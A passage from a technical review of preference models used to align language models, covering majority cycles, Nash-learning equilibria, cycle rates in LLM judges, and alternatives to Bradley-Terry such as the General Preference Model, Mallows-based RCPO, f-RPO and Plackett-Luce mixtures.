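Liu and colleagues require only that the reward be higher for one response than for another whenever more than half of the raters prefer the first. It doesn't have to reproduce the size of the majority. They also assume that no pair is tied, which is always true when an odd number of raters give complete rankings. They prove that a suitable reward exists exactly when there is no majority cycle.

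The previous section showed why no reward can agree with every majority when there is a cycle. Conversely, if there is no cycle, such a reward exists. To construct it, we place the responses in a line one at a time, putting each new response directly in front of the first one it beats, or at the end if it beats none. Since there are no ties, any response just ahead of the new one must beat it, so every response in the line beats the next one. Each response also beats everything further down the line, because a later response that beat an earlier one would complete a cycle. Rewards that decrease along the line therefore agree with every majority.

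If there is any cycle, there is a cycle of three. Suppose the shortest cycle has at least four responses, where $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and so on down to $y_r$, which beats $y_1$. If $y_r$ also beat $y_2$, leaving out $y_1$ would give a shorter cycle. So $y_2$ beats $y_r$, and $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_r$ form a cycle of three. A developer can therefore test for cycles by checking only triples.

Checking only groups of three responses can miss a cycle when there are ties. Suppose four raters rank responses A, B, C and D, from best to worst, as ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each by three raters to one. These four responses form a cycle, but A ties with C and B ties with D, so no three of them do.

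### The chance of a cycle

Liu and colleagues randomly drew the shares of a population holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6 per cent of the populations drawn this way produced cycles. These populations were hypothetical, and real ones may be very different.

Their theorems concern a panel of $m \ge 3$ raters who each rank $n$ responses independently. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

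$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. With three raters and three responses, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings are cyclic, or 1 in 18. For a longer list, the proof divides the responses into separate groups of three. The raters' orders within one group are independent of their orders within another, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3 \rfloor}$. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least 16 per cent for nine responses, 44 per cent for 30 and 82 per cent for 90.

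These are only lower bounds, because the proof leaves out triples that draw on more than one group. For four responses, the bound is 5.6 per cent, but counting all the cases gives 17 per cent.

The result also holds when the raters' rankings follow Plackett-Luce with strengths between fixed limits $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\max}$. (Liu and colleagues call this the Luce model and distinguish it from Plackett-Luce, but their formula for the probability of a ranking is the same.) Any order of three responses then has a probability of at least $(s_{\min}/s_{\max})^2/6$. For three raters, or for five or more, a group of three is therefore cyclic with probability at least

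$$\left(\frac{s_{\min}^2}{6\,s_{\max}^2}\right)^m$$

With four raters, who can't produce a cycle of three, the proof uses groups of four instead.

The convergence is still exponential in $n$, but the guarantee can be extremely weak. If the strongest response is 2.5 times as strong as the weakest, as in the running example, the formula guarantees a 50 per cent chance of a cycle with three raters only once there are about 110,000 responses. Cycles will become common with far fewer responses, though the theorem doesn't give a number.

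### How a panel can cycle when the model cannot

A panel's majorities can form a cycle even though Plackett-Luce win probabilities never can, because a panel is only a sample. For example, if responses A, B and C have strengths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, three raters may happen to return the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The table shows how often panels of different sizes would produce a cycle over three responses.

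| Raters on the panel | Three equal strengths | Strengths 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 3.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| 101 | 8.7% | under 0.01% |

When the strengths differ, cycles disappear in a large panel because its vote shares settle close to the true win probabilities. Adding raters doesn't remove the cycles if the strengths are equal, since each rater is then equally likely to prefer either response in a pair.

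Liu and colleagues keep the panel size fixed and add responses. Because the strengths stay within fixed limits, more and more responses have nearly equal strengths, and the panel orders these almost at random. Eventually, the majority preferences among some of them form a cycle. The theorem therefore applies to the majority of a finite panel, not to the probabilities that generate its rankings.

Whether such a cycle matters depends on whom the developer wants to satisfy. If the three raters are a committee that decides by majority, the cycle is real and no reward can reproduce it. If they represent a larger public, the cycle may be sampling error, and fitting Plackett-Luce strengths may still be appropriate. Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained with RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. That follows for the committee, but the theorem doesn't establish it for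 the public, because it assumes that the public's preferences contain no cycle.

A panel of three can also miss a cycle that exists in the population, so it is a poor test of whether there is one. Three raters drawn from the previous section's cyclic population would show the cycle only 21 per cent of the time.

### Short lists and single raters

Much training data can't contain a majority cycle, because two responses can't form one and neither can one person's complete ranking, however many responses it contains. Even OpenAI's lists for InstructGPT had only four to nine responses.

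Cycles are more common when different people judge different pairs. In the running example, independent verdicts on the three pairs form a cycle 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3.9 per cent for majority verdicts from three raters who each rank the whole list. A dataset of separately judged pairs would therefore contain many apparent cycles even if the Bradley-Terry model held exactly. These do little harm, because fitting the model to enough data averages them out.

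A real cycle can also go unnoticed. If raters compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the fitted model will put the three responses in a consistent order, however raters would have judged A against C. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) raises this as an objection to RLHF.

The results for large $n$ are more relevant to the trained policy, which chooses among all the texts the model could write. The theorem assumes that strengths stay within fixed limits, so it may not cover all possible texts, most of which are gibberish. It would apply to a large set of decent answers that raters find hard to separate. Liu and colleagues caution that raters usually rank only a few responses. They add that training normally stops before the policy converges, so preference collapse is partial in practice.

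### When the Nash policy gives more than one response

A Condorcet winner is a response that a majority prefers to each of the others. Liu and colleagues also prove that, in Nash learning with no ties and no penalty for leaving the reference model, the Nash policy mixes several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner.

If a Condorcet winner exists, it beats every policy that sometimes gives another response, so no mixed policy can be an equilibrium. Conversely, a policy that always gives the same response is an equilibrium only if that response wins at least half the time against every other. If no two responses tie, it must win more than half the time, so it is a Condorcet winner.

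The Nash policy may give a single response every time even when preferences contain a cycle. For example, if A, B and C beat each other in a circle but a fourth response, D, beats all three, the policy always gives D.

For a fixed panel and strengths within fixed limits, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists shrinks, apart from logarithmic factors, in proportion to

$$n^{\,1 - m/\lceil m/2 \rceil}$$

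With $n$ equally strong responses, the chance that one of them beats every other by majority scales as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for three raters, $n^{-2/3}$ for five and $1/n$ for any even number. A rough calculation for three raters and 10,000 responses shows where the square root comes from. A winner can't have any other response above it in two of the three rankings. If a response is 100th in all three, then on average about 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 response is above it in any given pair of rankings. The winner therefore has to be in roughly the top 1 per cent of every ranking. Each response has a one in a million chance of this, so the chance that any of the 10,000 manages it is about 1 per cent, which is $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$.

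The researchers checked the rate by simulating a million panels per setting, with three to six raters and up to 400 responses, and the results matched. They also proved that the probability still goes to zero when some raters rank the responses arbitrarily, as long as enough others (always more than half of the panel) follow the Luce model.

A short list of responses usually has a winner, meaning one that a majority of raters prefers to each of the others. When three raters rank equally strong responses at random, there is a winner 94 per cent of the time with three responses and 89 per cent with four. For lists of the length that developers collect, the Nash policy would therefore mostly put all its probability on one response.

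Mixing may preserve only some minority preferences, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a way to preserve them. They prove that the responses always divide into tiers, with everything in a higher tier beating everything in a lower one, and that the Nash policy uses only the top tier, and possibly not all of it. In one of their examples, four responses form a single tier. The policy gives each of three responses a third of the time and never gives the fourth, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the other three.

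### Measured rates

No one seems to have published how often majority cycles occur among people who judge language model responses. Liu and colleagues cite a study that found a Condorcet cycle in a large electorate, but a single case doesn't show how often cycles occur.

Researchers have measured cycles in AI judges' verdicts much more often, but they count cycles within a single judge's verdicts, which are different from cycles in a panel's majority preferences. Liu and colleagues' theorems assume that every rater is consistent, so they don't cover the additional cycles that an inconsistent judge can cause.

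In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared three models at a time on their answers to instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. They showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged its preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates for long-form answers to questions, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on 16 summaries of each of 100 documents. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), JEV, an automated judge for political science research, compared every pair of 80 responses and produced 639 cycles in 82,160 triples.

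| Judge | Material | Circular verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 20.9–22.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Answers to instructions | 4.0–8.5% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Long-form answers | 15.3% |
| Llama-4 | Long-form answers | 12.2% |
| GPT-4o | Long-form answers | 4.7% |
| Four models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | Summaries | 0.8–4.1% |
| JEV | Political science responses | 0.8% |

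Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25 per cent of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. The rates aren't directly comparable across materials, because close answers are harder to order than obviously different ones. Most of these judges are models from 2023 to 2025, well behind the best current ones.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that circular verdicts are common and that weaker judges produce more of them. This trend may not be steady, since *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues (2026) that more capable judges are not always more consistent.

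### How much of it is noise

Most of the inconsistency seems to come from comparisons between responses of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo's inconsistency rate was highest, at 8.5 per cent, when all three answering models were about equally good. *Pair Difficulty Matters* also reports Wang and colleagues' finding that ties account for 85 to 90 per cent of violations. A judge might call A and B equal and B and C equal, but still prefer A to C. This need not be irrational, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

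JEV's verdicts show the same pattern. In one study, JEV judged 27,367 pairs in both orders, and swapping the order changed the winner in about 9 per cent of them. In 98 per cent of those reversals, JEV had given its choice a probability below 0.7. Swapping the order never changed the winner when the probability was above 0.95.

Random errors alone could produce rates like GPT-4-Turbo's, so such rates are not by themselves evidence against Bradley-Terry. Suppose a judge's verdicts follow Bradley-Terry exactly, with independent errors, and three responses are equally spaced in reward. If the judge picks the better of two neighbours 85 per cent of the time, 4.4 per cent of triples will be circular. At 80 per cent accuracy, 7.5 per cent will be.

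In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, half or more of the documents had no violations and a few had many. The paper argues that the violations are therefore not random noise. But the uneven spread is also consistent with random noise, because the documents with many violations were typically those whose summaries differed only subtly in quality, which is where random errors would reverse the most verdicts.

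*Who can we trust?* (2026) fits a version of the Bradley-Terry model that estimates how reliable each judge is. Judges with higher estimated reliability had fewer cycles, with correlations of 0.90 on summaries and 0.93 on dialogue. This is weaker evidence for the noise explanation than it seems, because a judge with many circular verdicts fits any single ranking badly and so tends to get a low reliability estimate.

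Some of the inconsistency is systematic. Xu and colleagues found that judges' tendency to favour an answer because it came first or second was an important cause of cycles, though not the only one. Showing the answers in both orders helps. Rewording the judge's instructions seems to help less. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that earlier researchers tried six prompt templates with limited success.

These errors mostly disappear in averages. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no cycle among 20 answering models. When they then fitted Bradley-Terry to every pairing of the models, instead of comparing each one with a single baseline, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, rose from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. Bradley-Terry can therefore help clean up inconsistent verdicts even though it is a false model of them.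 Removing the cycles directly helped less. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, deleting or reversing verdicts to break cycles improved on simple win rates for only one judge in four.

The size of preferences is a bigger problem for Bradley-Terry than their direction. If $i$ beats $j$ and $j$ beats $k$, the model requires $i$ to beat $k$ by at least the larger of those two margins. JEV got the direction right in 98.4 per cent of triples but met this stricter condition in only 80.2 per cent, so counting cycles would miss most of the failures.

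### What the General Preference Model gains

If real preferences do contain cycles, a developer needs a model that can represent them. The previous section introduced the vectors that Zhang and colleagues use in place of rewards. Their General Preference Model can give each response several pairs of coordinates, $(u_{il}, v_{il})$, and adds up the results:

$$\log \frac{P(i \succ j)}{P(j \succ i)} = \sum_l \bigl(u_{il}\,v_{jl} - v_{il}\,u_{jl}\bigr)$$

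Another component weights each pair of coordinates according to the prompt, so accuracy, for example, could count for more in a factual question than in a request for a poem.

With $K$ pairs of coordinates, the model can reproduce any set of win rates among $K$ responses, provided none is exactly 0 or 1. Let $v_i$ be 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, and let $u_i$ list half of response $i$'s log-odds against each response. The first product in the formula is then half of the required log-odds and the second is minus half, so their difference is the required log-odds. This construction stores the whole table of preferences, so it doesn't show that a network can learn them from data. Zhang and colleagues used between one and four pairs in their experiments.

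The General Preference Model was tested on four small sets of cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 examples each, built from UltraFeedback's ratings of honesty, helpfulness and other qualities. The cycles came from switching criteria between comparisons, so that A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty again. The General Preference Model predicted 100 per cent of the preferences in all four sets. The Bradley-Terry reward model scored 50.0 per cent on one set and between 61.6 and 62.9 per cent on the other three. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so the three higher scores are close to the maximum of 67 per cent.

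The test shows that the model can represent cycles, but not how common they are, because the researchers created them by changing the criterion. The test also reused the training data with different comparison pairs, so it doesn't measure performance on new prompts.

On RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models prefer good responses to bad ones, the average score rose from 74.9 to 82.3 per cent with Gemma-2B and from 90.6 to 91.9 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. Each higher score is the best result from four vector sizes. A model that gives each response a single reward could in principle get every pair in this test right, so the improvement probably comes from the network's extra flexibility rather than its ability to represent cycles.

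Zhang and colleagues also used the two kinds of model to train Llama-3-8B over three rounds. Their method raises the probability of responses with high average log-odds against other responses from the current policy. GPT-4-Turbo judged the trained model's answers against its own on AlpacaEval. The length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Model used in training | Win rate, % | Length-controlled win rate, % |
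|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2 billion parameters | 44.2 | 42.2 |
| General Preference Model, 2 billion | 48.3 | 37.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion parameters | 38.6 | 40.4 |
| General Preference Model, 8 billion | 41.5 | 39.0 |

The General Preference Model raised the ordinary win rate but lowered the length-controlled one. Using it made answers 20 per cent longer than using Bradley-Terry did with the smaller model, and 65 per cent longer with the larger one. The third round of self-play preference optimisation, an existing training method, gave the same result for both sizes. Much of the apparent gain on this benchmark may therefore come from longer answers.

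## Other ranking models: Mallows and mixtures of groups

If Plackett-Luce fits badly, a developer can keep a single reward per response and change the rule that turns rewards into rankings, or keep the Plackett-Luce rule and give each group of people its own rewards. The second option can represent a majority cycle.

### From a ranking model to a loss

*Beyond Pairwise* sets out a general recipe, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization (RCPO). The developer picks a ranking model that gives an observed ranking $\mu$ of a candidate list $S$ the probability

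$$P(\mu \mid S, x) = g\bigl(\mu,\, S,\, \{r(x,y)\}_{y \in S}\bigr)$$

The function $g$ can take many forms, as long as it depends on the prompt and the responses only through the rewards and its logarithm is easy to differentiate. Replacing each reward with DPO's implicit reward $h$ and minimising $-\log g$ then trains the policy by maximum likelihood. Bradley-Terry gives DPO, and Plackett-Luce gives the top-choice loss or the full-ranking loss, depending on the data. SimPO follows the same approach with Bradley-Terry but computes the reward differently.

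### The Mallows model

The Mallows model, which dates from 1957, starts from a central ranking $\mu_0$. Other rankings become less likely with their distance $d$ from it:

$$P(\mu) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(\mu,\,\mu_0)}}{\sum_{\mu'} \phi^{\,d(\mu',\,\mu_0)}}$$

The dispersion $\phi$ lies between 0 and 1. Almost everyone gives the central ranking when $\phi$ is close to 0, and the rankings become more varied as it increases, until all are about equally common near 1.

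Kendall's distance, a common choice, counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. With most distances, finding the probability of a choice from a short list requires adding up the probabilities of all the complete rankings that agree with it. RCPO uses the reverse major index, for which this sum has a simple form. This distance depends only on the order of neighbouring responses. If the responses in places $t$ and $t+1$ of a list of $K$ are in the wrong order, that adds $K - t$ to the distance. In a list of three, having the first two responses in the wrong order therefore adds 2, and having the last two in the wrong order adds 1.

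The table compares this model, with central ranking A, B, C and $\phi = 0.6$, with the running example.

| Ranking | Distance | Mallows | Plackett-Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.319 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.191 | 0.200 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0.115 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 1 | 0.191 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.115 | 0.125 |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.069 | 0.075 |

The first-place shares are almost the same, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.18 under Mallows, where each share is $\phi$ times the one before. The models differ most when B comes first. A is then more likely to come second under Plackett-Luce, but under this Mallows variant C, the weakest response, comes second 62.5 per cent of the time. This happens because the variant compares only neighbours, and the only neighbours out of order in B, C, A are C and A, near the bottom. Under Kendall's distance, B, A, C would be more likely than B, C, A.

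In any pair, the better response wins with probability $1/(1+\phi)$, or 0.625 here, however far apart the two are. Luce's axiom fails because the odds of A against C for first place are 2.78 with B on the list and 1.67 without it. Near-duplicates are still a problem without the axiom. Adding a copy of A just behind A pushes B into third place in the central ranking and cuts its first-place share from 31 to 17 per cent, a bigger fall than under Plackett-Luce.

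### The Mallows losses and their gradients

RCPO sets the reward to minus the response's position in the central ranking. If raters mark only the best response, the Mallows loss is then $-\log\phi$ times the number of responses that the policy scores above the winner, plus a constant. A count changes in jumps and gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so RCPO replaces each jump with a logistic function:

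$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = -\log\phi(x)\sum_{j \neq w}\sigma(h_j - h_w)$$

When raters rank the top $k$ of $K$ responses, the smoothed loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{top-}k} = -\log\phi(x)\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k-1}(K-i)\,\sigma(h_{i+1}-h_i) + \sum_{j>k}\sigma(h_j-h_k)\right]$$

$\phi(x)$ is unknown, so RCPO substitutes the entropy of the language model's next-token predictions, as a fraction of the maximum entropy. A prompt with a fraction of 0.1 gets a weight of 2.30, and one with 0.5 gets 0.69. The entropy measures how sure the model is of its next token, which may be only weakly related to how much raters agree.

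For a single pair, the gradients of the two models emphasise different comparisons. The table leaves out the factors $\beta$ and $-\log\phi$.

| Winner's lead in implicit reward | −4 | 0 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Mallows | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The Bradley-Terry loss has its largest gradients on the comparisons that the policy gets most wrong. The Mallows loss has its largest gradients on close comparisons and very small ones on those the policy gets badly wrong. This helps when the label is wrong, but it slows learning when the label is correct.

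With longer lists, the runner-up's place has surprisingly little effect at first. These are the initial coefficients for five responses:

| | Ranked 1st | Ranked 2nd | Each of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce, best only | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Plackett-Luce, top two | +0.80 | +0.55 | −0.45 |
| Mallows, best only | +1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Mallows, top two | +1.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

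At first, the top-two Mallows loss pushes the runner-up down as hard as it does the unranked responses. It starts to raise the runner-up only when the winner's implicit reward is about 1.1 higher.

Minimising the smoothed Mallows loss also doesn't make the policy match the raters' first-place shares. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 5 to 3, and let $g$ be A's lead in implicit reward. Ignoring its weight, the average pairwise loss is $0.625\,\sigma(-g) + 0.375\,\sigma(g) = 0.625 - 0.25\,\sigma(g)$. This keeps falling as $g$ grows, so even a bare majority for A pushes the policy towards always giving A. The Bradley-Terry loss is instead minimised at $g = 0.51$, where the policy's implied preference matches the raters'.

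### Richer data or a better model?

To test RCPO, the researchers had each of three models write five responses to each of about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A single reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, ranked each set of five. Methods that needed pairs were trained on the highest- and lowest-ranked responses. GPT-4.1-mini compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4-Turbo's on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2. It also compared them with an older GPT-4's on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. The table gives win rates in per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last column repeats Arena-Hard with GPT-5-mini as the judge.

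| Data and model | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Second judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.4 | 24.8 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| Pairs, Bradley-Terry (DPO) | 40.2 | 41.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| Pairs, Mallows | 48.7 | 39.3 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Best of five, Plackett-Luce | 48.1 | 41.3 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Best of five, Mallows | 51.2 | 39.2 | 36.3 | 25.4 |
| Top two of five, Plackett-Luce | 47.7 | 40.1 | 35.8 | 24.9 |
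| Top two of five, Mallows | 53.0 | 42.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

On the ordinary AlpacaEval score, replacing pairs with the best of five raised the Bradley-Terry/Plackett-Luce result by 7.9 points, and also knowing the runner-up added nothing. With the data held fixed, switching to Mallows added 8.5 points for pairs, 3.1 for the best of five and 5.3 for the top two. Richer data and the Mallows model each seem to help, but together they add less than the sum of their separate gains.

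Most of this advantage disappears in other comparisons. After the correction for length, Mallows scores lower than its counterpart in two of the three comparisons, and SimPO has the highest score, 44.2. With the second judge, Mallows with the top two responses is level with plain DPO. The paper counts DPO and SimPO as special cases of RCPO, so its headline lead of 19.5 points on AlpacaEval is over IPO, another pairwise method. The lead over DPO is 12.8 points, or 0.7 after the length correction.

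The other two models also gave mixed results. On Gemma-2-9B, Mallows with the top two responses beat DPO on the ordinary AlpacaEval score (59.8 against 56.1) but lost on the length-controlled one (55.6 against 58.0). On Mistral-7B, it scored higher than SimPO on both AlpacaEval measures but lower on Arena-Hard.

Recording more of the ranking made little difference. Models trained with the Mallows loss scored 51.2 on AlpacaEval when the training data recorded only the best of five responses, 53.0 with the top two, 52.6 with the top three and 51.1 with the complete ranking, all with standard errors of about 1.7.

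A ranking of the top two of five responses implies seven pairs. DPO trained on all of these pairs scored 38.5 on AlpacaEval and took 11.5 hours, while Plackett-Luce scored 47.7 on the same rankings and took 3.5 hours. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that splitting a ranking into pairs loses little information, but the gap in scores is too large for lost information to be a plausible cause. A more likely cause is the overfitting that OpenAI ran into when it shuffled pairs from the same prompt across its dataset.

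The experiment doesn't show which ranking model describes people better. Its rankings came from a reward model with fixed scores, which always gives the same ranking, so there was no disagreement for either ranking model to describe.

### Why one reward still can't produce a cycle

Like Plackett-Luce, the Mallows model can't represent a majority cycle, because in any pair the response with the higher reward wins more than half of the comparisons. RCPO's assumption doesn't strictly rule out cycles, since $g$ could order rewards like hours on a clock face, so that each one has another ahead of it, though a developer would be unlikely to call such numbers rewards.

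For the three-group population from earlier, the best Mallows fit has the central ranking A, B, C and $\phi = 0.46$. Its average loss per ranking is 1.55, compared with 1.775 for Plackett-Luce and 1.081 for the true probabilities. Mallows fits better than Plackett-Luce because B, C, A, which 35 per cent of people chose, is only one bad join away from the central ranking. However, it predicts that 68 per cent of people prefer A to C, when only 40 per cent do.

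### Ranked f-divergence training

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) uses no ranking model. Its method, f-RPO, turns the ranked lists into two distributions of responses, one mostly of high-ranked responses and the other mostly of low-ranked ones. It then trains the implicit reward to distinguish between them. An f-divergence measures how different two distributions are, and each choice of f-divergence gives a different loss.

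To fill the two distributions, the method picks a place $i$ with probability proportional to $K - i$, then a lower place $j$ with probability proportional to $j - i$. With total variation as the divergence, the loss for five responses simplifies to

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[0.40\,\sigma(h_1) + 0.26\,\sigma(h_2) + 0.07\,\sigma(h_3) - 0.19\,\sigma(h_4) - 0.54\,\sigma(h_5)\bigr]$$

When doubled, these weights are close to the initial coefficients of the full-ranking loss, which are +0.80, +0.55, +0.22, −0.28 and −1.28. Training therefore starts in nearly the same direction under both losses. They diverge later because Plackett-Luce compares responses with each other, whereas f-RPO compares each response with the reference model. With reverse KL, the other main version, the penalty grows exponentially if a highly ranked response becomes less likely than under the reference model.

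Haldar and colleagues prove that the best implicit reward never ranks a worse response above a better one, though it may tie them. The proof assumes that each response has a single true utility, which rules out cyclic preferences. Under total variation, the optimum depends only on whether a response appears more often in the first distribution than in the second, so it separates good responses from bad ones without ordering the responses within either group.

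The researchers trained models without previous instruction tuning on 1,675 prompts, each with five responses ranked by the Skywork reward model. They kept only lists with clear gaps between neighbouring scores. The table shows the percentage of AlpacaEval comparisons in which GPT-4.1-mini preferred the trained model's answer to that of the same model before training.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
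|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-ranking loss (Plackett-Luce) | 56.5 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 48.6 |
| RCPO with Mallows | 58.8 | 61.7 | 83.2 | 50.8 |
| f-RPO, reverse KL | 70.1 | 69.1 | 88.3 | 51.2 |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.2 | 65.8 | 94.8 | 55.3 |

Mallows beat Plackett-Luce on all four models, which gives RCPO some independent support, but these win rates are not corrected for length either. All the methods used the same learning rate and the same $\beta$, and training lasted only about 105 steps. A loss that suited those settings would have had an advantage.

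The researchers also checked whether the trained models' own probabilities ranked new responses correctly. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the rank correlation with the reward model was 0.05 after training with Plackett-Luce and 0.15 with reverse KL. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.48, although Plackett-Luce was slightly better at identifying the top response. Training on all the pairs with ordinary DPO gave 0.04 for the 1.5B model and 0.45 for the 7B model, so using whole rankings instead of pairs mattered much less than changing the loss from Plackett-Luce to reverse KL.

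### Groups with their own rewards

The other way to drop a single Plackett-Luce model is to use several. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, describe a population as a mixture of types, each with its own reward function. If group $g$ makes up a fraction $w_g$ of the population, the probability of a ranking is

$$P(\mu) = \sum_g w_g\, P_g(\mu)$$

where each $P_g$ is a Plackett-Luce model. Any share of people is a weighted average over the groups, and first-place shares are no exception. If the strengths within each group sum to 1, a response's first-place share is the average of its strengths, weighted by group size.

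The mixture itself is generally not Plackett-Luce. Take two groups of equal size whose strengths average to those of the running example.

| | Strengths of A, B, C | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Group 2 | 0.10, 0.55, 0.35 | 15% | 22% | 61% |
| Mixture (first-place shares) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 55% | 58% | 56% |
| One Plackett-Luce model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 63% | 71% | 60% |

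Only one set of strengths matches the mixture's first-place shares, and it gets all three pairs wrong. This is because most people who rank C first are in group 2, and they choose B when C is removed. As with the near-duplicates earlier, the top-choice loss can recover the shares for a fixed list, but predicting lower places or other lists requires the mixture.

A mixture can also represent a cycle. Suppose each of the three groups from the cyclic population has strengths in the ratio 100 to 10 to 1 for its first, second and third choices. The mixture then has 59 per cent preferring A to B, 68 per cent B to C, and 55 per cent C to A. More extreme ratios bring these figures as close as desired to the original 65, 75 and 60. Two groups of equal size cannot produce a cycle, because a majority then prefers A to B exactly when the sum of A's rewards in the two groups is higher than B's, and these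 sums put the responses in order.

### When rankings cannot reveal the groups

A mixture is only useful if the data can determine it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, restate a result by Zhao and colleagues from 2016. If raters rank $K$ responses and there are $G$ groups, with

$$K \le 2G - 1$$

then two different mixtures exist that give every ranking the same probability. In other words, the groups are not identifiable in general when $G$ exceeds half the length of the list. Lists of three already fail with two groups, lists of four with three, and OpenAI's longest lists, of nine, with five.

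To prove this, Li and colleagues consider groups that differ only in how much they like one response, A, and are indifferent between the others. The probability of a ranking then depends only on A's place, which can take $K$ values. $2G$ such groups outnumber these values, so some weighted combination of the groups' ranking probabilities must cancel to zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two mixtures with the same ranking probabilities. The published proof doesn't show that each mixture has at most $G$ groups, but for lists of three an exact example is easy to construct.

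| | Share of people | Strengths of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| First mixture | 44% | 0.10, 0.45, 0.45 |
| | 56% | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Second mixture | 70% | 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 |
| | 30% | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |

In both mixtures, A comes first for 38 per cent of people, second for 24 per cent and last for 38 per cent, and B and C are equally likely to take either remaining place. A developer could not work out from any number of rankings of these three responses whether the group that favours A is 56 per cent of people, or 30 per cent with a stronger preference.

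The limit is that some mixtures look the same in short lists, though others may still be recoverable from them. It also applies to rankings considered separately. If the developer knows that one person produced several rankings, those rankings together give more information about the person's group.

Pairwise comparisons reveal even less. The data for A and B give only the share of people who prefer A, which can't distinguish groups with firm, opposing preferences from individuals who waver. Comparing every pair doesn't solve the problem. The earlier population, split evenly between the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A, has a tie in every pair, and so does a population split evenly between A, C, B and B, C, A. These populations have no rankings in common, so complete rankings would distinguish them.

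### How MoPLEx fits a mixture

MoPLEx tries to get around the limit by making the lists longer. Before training, the base model writes extra responses to each prompt, and the method places them all below the ones that raters ranked, in no particular order. They add terms to the Plackett-Luce denominators. If a generated response with strength 0.1 joins A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has probability

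$$\frac{0.5}{1.1} \times \frac{0.3}{0.6} \times \frac{0.2}{0.3} = 0.152$$

As a check, the researchers scored the generated responses with models trained on UltraFeedback's ratings. Over 81 per cent scored below the existing responses, and none reached the top two.

Li and colleagues prove that the groups become identifiable with at least $G$ extra generated responses whose scores differ within every group. But the theorem assumes the developer knows the probability of every partial ranking of the longer list, including those in which the extra responses do well. In the training data, the extra responses always come last, because the method puts them there and no rater has judged them. A fitted model could give them strengths close to zero, leaving the original short ranking as the only evidence of who belongs to which group. The extra responses may still help training, but the theorem doesn't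 explain why.

Longer lists are also expensive, since every group's model has to score every response. MoPLEx computes the exact scores of only a few anchor responses and estimates the rest. A response's input embedding is the list of numbers that represents its tokens inside the model. If $y_0$ is an anchor and $e(y)$ is the embedding of $y$, the estimate is

$$h(y) \approx h(y_0) + \nabla_e h(y_0) \cdot \bigl(e(y) - e(y_0)\bigr)$$

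averaged over the anchors. The paper puts the error below 5 per cent for models of up to 34 billion parameters. That figure is the average squared relative error, so a typical error for the most distant responses tested is nearer 22 per cent. For the closest ones it is about 3 per cent.

The last step is expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit mixtures. It starts with equal group sizes and alternates between two calculations:

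1. For each ranking, compute the probability that it came from each group. In the two-group example above, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.45 in group 1 and 0.061 in group 2, so it belongs to group 1 with probability 0.45/0.511 = 0.88.
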